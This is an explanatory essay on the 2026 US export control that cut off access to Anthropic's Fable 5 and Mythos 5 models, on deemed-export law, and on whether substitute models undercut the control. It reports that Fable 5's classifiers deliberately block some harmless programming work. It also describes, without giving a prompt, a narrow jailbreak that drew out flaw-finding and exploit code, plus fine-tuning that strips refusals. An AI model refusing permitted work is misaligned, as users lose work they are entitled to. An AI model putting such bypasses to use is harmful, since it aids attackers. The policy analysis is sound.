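# Do export controls on AI model access work when other models share the same vulnerabilities?

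## What is an export control on access to an AI model?

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to people in other countries. Cremean (2026) describes US export controls as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across the border. The modern system dates from 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment. Congress extended the power to civilian goods two years later.

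In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Officials acted after researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Critics replied that other models could be made to do the same things, so losing access to Fable 5 would not hinder an attacker. Assessing that argument requires some knowledge of export law and of how developers safeguard their models.

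### Licences and deemed exports

Three US departments handle most export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for dual-use items, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The purposes Congress set out for the controls in the U.S. Code range from slowing the spread of weapons to preventing the disruption of critical infrastructure, which cyberattacks can cause.

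BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a number and a reason for control. The EAR cover much more than the list, since nearly everything made in the United States is "subject to" them. But according to BIS's *Part 734*, an item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most published information and software falls outside the EAR.

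A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. After an exporter applies, BIS has nine days to take a first step, such as granting the application or referring it to other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if they disagree, the dispute can go as far as the President. Exporting without a required licence is a crime, and the Congressional Research Service put the maximum penalty at $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation.

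BIS usually adds items to its list by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a specified export, without public rulemaking. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic also received the June directive as a letter.

A deemed export is one in which nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled design documents to an Indian engineer on its own premises, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies to source code, the human-readable text of a program, and to "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Letting a foreign person inspect either one counts as an export, and so does discussing its contents with them.

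The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that person's country. Under BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence governs, so an Indian citizen who later gains permanent residence in Britain counts as British. US permanent residents (green-card holders) and people with asylum are exempt. BIS reviewed only 1,320 deemed export licence applications in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it received, and some 44% of those 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals. The system is for employees and visiting researchers, whose identity documents a company has already seen. A company that runs a public AI service knows little about most of its users.

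### Weights, hosted access and outputs

Exports of physical goods are fairly easy to police because a shipment is in one place at a time, has a named recipient, and leaves the sender's possession. US officials can also visit the buyer afterwards to check that the goods are where they should be. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observed that export rules developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, and asked what the item is when the product is a model that anyone can call at any time. There are at least three possible answers.

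The most natural thing to control is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds them can run a copy, given enough computing power. BIS tried to control weights in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a control on certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Weights that anyone could download stayed uncontrolled, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally did so in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. That document also restricts the remote use of American chips in overseas data centres, which limits access to computing power but does not restrict access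 to models.

Model weights are harder to police than physical goods because they are a file. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Publication makes enforcement harder still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall open weights after release.

Most users of a commercial model, however, have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would therefore miss ordinary users and mainly affect the provider's own foreign staff. A government that wants to stop foreigners from using the model has to control hosted access, and lawyers dispute whether such access is an export.

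Hosted access is in one respect easier to control than physical goods, because the provider can withdraw it. Anthropic switched off both models within hours of the June letter. Withdrawing access from only some people is harder. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

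The last candidate is certain kinds of model output, such as working code for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers these, since instructions for making or using a controlled item are technology regardless of who writes them. Controlling these outputs would be the most precise approach, and I suspect the hardest to apply.

The provider cannot list the items in advance, because the model writes each answer on request. The same answer can also be used for defense or attack, since a list of a program's security holes helps its maintainers fix them and helps an attacker break in. A person or a filter therefore has to judge every exchange.

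### Safeguards and jailbreaks

An export control restricts who can use a model based on their nationality. Developers already run safeguards that filter requests by content, and the June directive came after a failure in those safeguards.

A hosted model usually has several layers of protection because any one of them may fail. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Staff also review past usage patterns for signs of an attacker, so they can close the account even if the other layers missed it.

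The trained refusals are the only safeguard included with a model's weights. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, and no provider monitors their use. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also get around built-in safeguards, such as these refusals, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they show how much can depend on these layers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

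Classifiers sometimes allow harmful requests and block harmless ones, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's to block too much. They block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for security holes. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. As a result, the model refuses some ordinary programming work.

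A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. For instance, a certain wording might get the model to look for one type of flaw but do nothing else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviour, so an attacker could go from finding a flaw to exploiting it without a new trick at each step. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only the safety margin or ambiguous requests, and it classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. It knew of no universal one, though it thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

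Anthropic had an obvious interest in that verdict, but the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks is still useful. A narrow jailbreak can be harmful, because one behaviour may be all an attacker needs. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring breadth separately from "capability gain", which is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.

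### Two meanings of a shared vulnerability

The claim that other models share Fable 5's vulnerability can mean that the same jailbreak works on several models, which is known as transfer. It can also mean capability overlap, where several models can produce the same dangerous result, perhaps without a jailbreak.

Suppose a user pastes in the code of a file-sharing program and asks for a flaw that would let a stranger read other people's files. A capable model with good safeguards blocks the request. The user rephrases the request as a routine code review, and the model points to the line where the program fails to check a file's location.

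The user then tries the same wording on an older model that also refused the plain request. The wording works there too, but the model is too weak to do the job, so it lists several imaginary problems and misses the real one. In this case the jailbreak transfers even though the models' capabilities do not overlap, and a user who loses the strong model and has only the weak one can no longer do the job.

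Suppose another model is nearly as good as the strong one, and its developer never blocked questions about security flaws. The user asks plainly and gets the right line. No jailbreak has transferred, because there was no safeguard to bypass, but the user no longer needs the strong model for this task. The result would be the same if this model had safeguards that stopped the code-review wording but not some other wording.

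So whether a control denies an attacker anything depends mainly on overlap. Transfer matters less directly, by affecting how much work an attacker must do to use the substitute's capabilities when the substitute is also guarded.

Overlap between models also varies by task. A model that spots one missing check may fail to find a flaw spread across ten files, or may find it but be unable to exploit it. Anthropic made an overlap argument in June when it reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. That is good evidence about those flaws, but much weaker evidence about everything else a jailbroken Fable 5 might do.

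Security researchers also call those software flaws vulnerabilities, which adds to the confusion. The missing check is a flaw in the file-sharing program, not in any model. The program's maintainers can fix it, after which no model can help anyone exploit it in an updated copy. Improving Fable 5's classifiers leaves the flaw in place.

Export law has long called one form of capability overlap "foreign availability". Under BIS's *Part 768*, it exists when a country can in fact obtain an item of comparable quality from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Comparable quality includes function, performance and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. An exporter can claim foreign availability after BIS refuses a licence. If the Commerce Secretary agrees, the Secretary lifts the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign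 policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments concerned to end the foreign supply.

The test fits AI models only in part. Quantity means little for a file that anyone can copy, but the requirement of a non-US source matters a great deal. Kimi K2.7 could count, but GPT-5.5 would not, however many flaws it found, because it is American and the US government could try to restrict it too. The procedure is also slow. The Secretary has four months to decide on an exporter's claim, while the June control lasted 18 days.

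Part 768 applies only to national security controls, and it still cites a 1979 statute that Congress repealed in 2018. Congress kept the underlying idea in the replacement statute, declaring that controls are most effective when several countries apply them together and that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. It did not forbid unilateral controls, but said they should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests.

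## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The restrictions lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. Officials had been uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models for some weeks before the restrictions began, partly because of who could use them.

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms and then added about 40 US software companies. Anthropic then proposed 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials it had added about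 50 more.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over this company (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic cut the company off, though a source close to Anthropic said the threat had not been needed. Herrera and Nolan summarise Washington Post reporting that the affair damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

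Anthropic and the US government were also in court. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Officials say that dispute was unrelated to the export controls.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for AI models with strong hacking abilities. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models qualified.

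The order also states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that section. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

An administration official later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the order was a week old and agencies still had until August to design the scheme, so a company could at most have followed the order's spirit.

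Whether Anthropic did so is in dispute. The company had worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it says the government explicitly approved the release. But an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. These claims are hard to reconcile unless different officials told the company different things.

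### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, they got it to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the finding. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else, and that officials then sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Either way, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

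Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials said he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the request. Three calls followed with a group that included Bessent, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than one that removed all safeguards. A White House official said the officials had already run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. People on Anthropic's side say the company had 90 minutes to comply.

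Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of a copy, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review identifies it as an "is informed" letter. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

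The letter was vague about the danger. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that it mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. It gave no details of the jailbreak. The rule applied to every country, including allies, so it covered far more people than that concern would suggest. Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products from within China, so on paper the new rule mostly affected people elsewhere. The most likely reason for such a broad rule is diversion, the export officials' term for a barred user getting an item through someone who is allowed to have it.

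### The officials' case

The main public account came from David Sacks, an adviser to the President who had earlier run AI policy at the White House. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the control. Other officials called the control a last resort after hours of asking.

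Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, contrary to its own principles. The charge was awkward because Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then released the same underlying model to the public, relying on its safeguards. When someone got past those safeguards, officials had only the company's assurance that nothing worse would follow. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway.

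Critics asked why the government had singled out Anthropic when every model can be jailbroken. According to Nolan, an official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model crossing that threshold would have to go through the government before release. This is the administration's best reply, because it concerns capability overlap rather than transfer. But it depends on what some wider jailbreak might unlock, since Amazon's technique, if Anthropic is right, had unlocked nothing special.

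The administration has not published the assessment behind its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting their view fairly, that view is difficult to reconcile with an emergency on 12 June. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

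### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, other public models could find them without any bypass, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

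Anthropic then argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and had said so at the launch. It had therefore aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

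The complaint about verbal evidence is a fair criticism of the government's procedure, but Anthropic had other sources of information. It said in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive, and Amazon had already told it about the finding. In that statement, Anthropic described the technique only as a way of finding flaws. It first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June post, where it said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

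Both sides agree that the bypass worked and that Amodei would not withdraw the model that Friday. They disagree about how much the bypass mattered and whether Anthropic refused to fix it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. The eventual fix required training a new classifier, so withdrawing the model was probably the only demand Anthropic could have met within 90 minutes.

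Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". No public evidence shows which it was, though the fights over the Pentagon contract and the Korean company probably worsened relations between Anthropic and the government.

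### Chinese access and the classified tests

Two other explanations circulated in June, one with better evidence than the other. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported for Semafor that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The story relies on one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion may be a garbled version of the Korean affair, which is better supported because the White House itself described it to Axios. It is safe to say that officials worried about China obtaining Mythos through a partner, but there is no good public evidence that it did.

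Mythos was tested on classified US government systems. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official was later more careful, saying in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the exercise together and that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Warner spoke two days after Mythos 5 came out, so the tests probably used the April model.

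The Associated Press does not link these results to the directive, but they would explain an official's remark in the 12 June *Scoop* that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The 2 June order had given agencies 30 days to prioritise defending those systems.

Officials gave several reasons for the control, and each implies a different test of whether it worked. If they wanted Anthropic to repair a safeguard, the control worked once the company had done so, regardless of what attackers could find elsewhere. If they wanted to keep a capability from foreign intelligence services, it worked only if those services had no good substitute. If they wanted to allow time for repairs, substitutes had to stay out of reach only until the repairs were done.

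### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington that weekend for talks, which had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Meanwhile, more than 80 security executives and researchers had asked the government to lift the controls.

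The Commerce Department first eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

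The government first released Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because the government knew the listed organisations, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. It would be strange if the jailbreak were the only concern, since Mythos 5 users have less need of one.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a third letter, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, to report malicious activity, and to "proactively detect and address security risks" (quoted in techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic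 broke its commitments.

Anthropic set out its side of the bargain in more detail:

- Government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
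- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will help draw up a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Much of this resembles the scheme that the 2 June order called voluntary. It is now less voluntary for Anthropic, because Lutnick has tied the company's commitments to the threat of a new licence requirement.

Anthropic also trained a classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. That is well short of the unbreakable safeguards officials had reportedly demanded. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. The classifier may therefore have changed which model finds these particular flaws more than whether a user can find them.

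Some organisations still lacked access after the legal control ended. On 30 June, only the approved US organisations had Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and later letters

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview would go to 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

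OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June. It described the arrangement as voluntary, but not its preferred way to release a model. CAISI ran further tests, and on 7 July OpenAI said it would open the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

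The restriction on GPT-5.6 was a request, not an export control, and it limited Americans as well as foreigners. But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been risky. Kessler came close to saying so at the July hearing, where, according to S&P Global, he said AI developers now knew that BIS could "limit the dissemination of the models" of any company that ignored the scheme in the June order.

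The request also affected which substitutes were available. If GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale in late June, anyone without access to Fable 5 could have switched to a new American competitor. The government delayed that by holding back both models, but GPT-5.5 and other existing models stayed available throughout.

No other AI developer is publicly known to have received a letter like Anthropic's since June. This is weak evidence that none has, because BIS sends such letters privately. The public learned of this one because Anthropic had to explain why two of its products had become unavailable.

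### What 18 days can show

The episode is good evidence of the government's power over a hosted model. One letter to one company took two models offline worldwide in under five hours, which no government could do to weights that people had already downloaded. It also brought concessions within three weeks. But the episode exposed a practical limit, because a rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans too. The permission of 26 June avoided this by naming approved organisations, which works for a hundred partners but is much less workable for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

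We can learn far less about attackers from the shutdown. Neither the government nor Anthropic has publicly identified an attack that it stopped or delayed. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Anyone who wanted it could reasonably wait, because Anthropic said from the first evening that it was working to restore access, and one of its executives predicted on 18 June that the models would be back within days. People would have much more reason to look for a substitute if they expected a control to last for years.

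A before-and-after comparison would not help much either. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier and closer government monitoring, so a later fall in misuse could be due to any of these changes. The effect on foreign suppliers is also too slow to have appeared in June. Politicians in France and Britain responded to the shutdown by calling for less dependence on American AI, but building a competitive model takes far longer than 18 days.

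The settlement also didn't address models outside US control. Isaac Harris, who runs the Frontier Security Institute, an AI and national security nonprofit, told Reuters that the United States now seemed to have a process for its own models. He said there was "still a question mark" over what the administration would do about equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

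## Does answering a prompt from a foreigner count as an export?

Answering a prompt from a foreigner is probably not an export under the law as BIS has read it since 2009. In his June letter, Lutnick assumed that it is. The legal case for that assumption is fairly strong for the few people who handle the models' weights, but weak for an ordinary user who types a question.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

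Lutnick cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, and a statute on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* bars companies from exporting anything subject to the EAR if they know it will go to military intelligence in a listed country. The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group that includes Iran and North Korea. "Military intelligence" here means the intelligence arms of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Other government spy agencies fall under a neighbouring section.

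Section 744.22 appealed to Lutnick because it covers items whether or not they are on BIS's control list, and because it lets BIS act before the exporter knows of any problem. BIS can tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in one of those countries, including by diversion.

The only obvious link between that power and a ban on all foreign nationals is the risk of diversion, since a Russian military-intelligence officer could use a Canadian civilian's account. But the officer could just as well use an American's account. It is also a stretch to call every export to every foreigner "specific". The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. BIS normally writes "is informed" letters about particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal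 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Anthropic would also have struggled to get a licence. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which would apply even to a request for a French hospital or one of Anthropic's British engineers.

Section 4817, which Congress wrote for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, fits the subject better but raises a procedural problem. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence, but only for technology that officials have identified through an interagency process, according to the text on FindLaw. The President leads that process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and it must include a public comment period.

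Fable 5 had been public for three days, so officials cannot have held a comment period on that model. They could reply that the government had identified AI as a whole years earlier. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, describes AI as a technology the United States had already flagged as high-risk. But on that reading, BIS could control any new AI product at once without further study, and the process would have little purpose. Kessler's claim that the law did not require other departments to review the letter seems to depend on either this reading or the view that section 744.22 was enough by itself.

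Lutnick did not rely on the only control that BIS had written specifically for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule's list entry for closed-model weights (4E091). The entry was still in the regulations in June because BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November, but it was not being enforced. Using it would have embarrassed the administration, which had said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". It also would not have covered ordinary users.

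### What counts as a release

Sections 744.22 and 4817 both apply only if there is an export or a similar transfer. Lutnick's letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and the "release of the model" to a foreign national. "Release" to a foreign national is the language of deemed exports.

BIS's own past advice is the main obstacle to treating an answer to a user abroad as an export. The law firm Wiley summarises that advice in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of hosted software. In its view, a company that runs a program on an American server and lets foreigners use it exports nothing, provided they cannot download the program and receive no code,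 licence key or controlled technology. Letting someone in Lagos use Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet fits that description closely.

For foreigners inside the United States, the answer depends on whether Anthropic has released "technology" or source code to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal something. "Merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough, and "potential access" is not enough. For example, an engineer with a key to a cabinet of controlled drawings has received nothing until the engineer opens it and reads them. The Harvard Law Review argues that answering a Fable 5 user's prompt is not a release, because the user sees only the model's answer and not its weights, architecture or source code.

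The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. An American firm can give a foreign employee in its California office a finished program, but may need a licence to show that employee the source code. This makes it harder for the government to argue that letting someone send questions to a program is a deemed export, since giving them the whole working program is not.

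According to the Harvard Law Review, giving an employee direct access to the weights probably does release technology, and Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export control law. Yet Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's own staff. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter as waiving licences for transfers "including deemed exports and reexports". So the Commerce Department was still treating a foreign employee's use of the model as a possible deemed export.

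Under that theory, Anthropic's customers would be exporters too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their foreign staff might be using Fable 5 through internal tools that call it in the background.

### Published software and informational materials

Even if access is an export, two exceptions might apply. The first is for published software, which the EAR exclude. The Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. Its weakness is that the public could use the model but not obtain a copy, so Anthropic would have to argue that offering access amounts to distributing the software, which is close to the government's own position. The defense would be weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

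The other exception is for "informational materials", such as books and films, which Congress has exempted from Treasury sanctions. The Harvard Law Review treats this as a limit on the Treasury that has no equivalent in the EAR. But section 4817 forbids the Commerce Secretary to use it against anything the sanctions exception describes. Lutnick cited section 4817, so he may have taken on a restriction that he could have avoided by relying on section 744.22 alone.

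It is unclear whether a hosted model, or the text it produces, counts as informational material. In the 1990s, opponents of encryption controls went to court over a similar question, whether computer code is speech.

### Arguments for the government

Rozenshtein suggests that certain outputs are themselves controlled technology, which avoids the problem of release. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user in Berlin, that code has plainly reached Berlin. BIS's advice on hosted software is compatible with this view, because it does not protect a company whose foreign users receive controlled technology.

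This theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention outputs or name any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. The Harvard Law Review also objects that an answer the model has not yet written is only potentially accessible, so BIS's 2016 position on potential access would apply.

Most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking. According to Rozenshtein, the government could justify blocking all of it only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous part. The legal justification therefore depends partly on how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. It may also matter whether the dangerous answers contained anything new. If a model only repeats information about a software flaw from a public database, the government would have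 trouble calling the answer controlled technology, because the EAR exclude most published information.

The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, giving that rival access starts to look like slowly transferring the model.

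The Harvard Law Review replies that an engineer can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, yet the EAR do not count sharing object code as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering. Still, the danger comes from large numbers of questions, which is a better reason to limit or monitor heavy use than to treat each answer as an export.

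Judges might side with the government anyway. Cremean argues that courts uphold agencies' decisions on exports, and that Congress wrote the 2018 statute broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively. Congress has also long accepted deemed exports, which already stretch the ordinary meaning of "export". But BIS would be asking a court to defer to an interpretation that conflicts with what it had told exporters for 17 years, and that it adopted in a private letter to one company.

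Treasury sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But sanctions rest on a different statute from the EAR, and the exception for informational materials applies to them directly. The Harvard Law Review considers sanctions an even weaker legal basis for restricting model access than the EAR.

### Does it matter legally that other models can do the same?

It matters somewhat under section 4817. When officials identify an emerging technology, they have to take into account:

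- how far foreign countries are developing it,
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and
- how effectively the controls would limit its spread to foreign countries.

Kimi K2.7 is directly relevant to foreign development. GPT-5.5 is American, so it is not, but it is relevant to effectiveness because a foreigner who can do the same task with it has the capability even if access to Fable 5 is restricted. In this respect, the statute is broader than BIS's foreign availability procedure.

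These are factors for officials to weigh, not conditions that a control must meet. Officials could accept that Chinese models match Fable 5 at finding simple flaws and still control Fable 5 because they expect it to do better on hard ones. So a shared capability does not make a control unlawful. A stronger challenge to the June letter would be that officials never considered the substitutes, but outsiders can't easily judge that while the officials' assessment stays secret.

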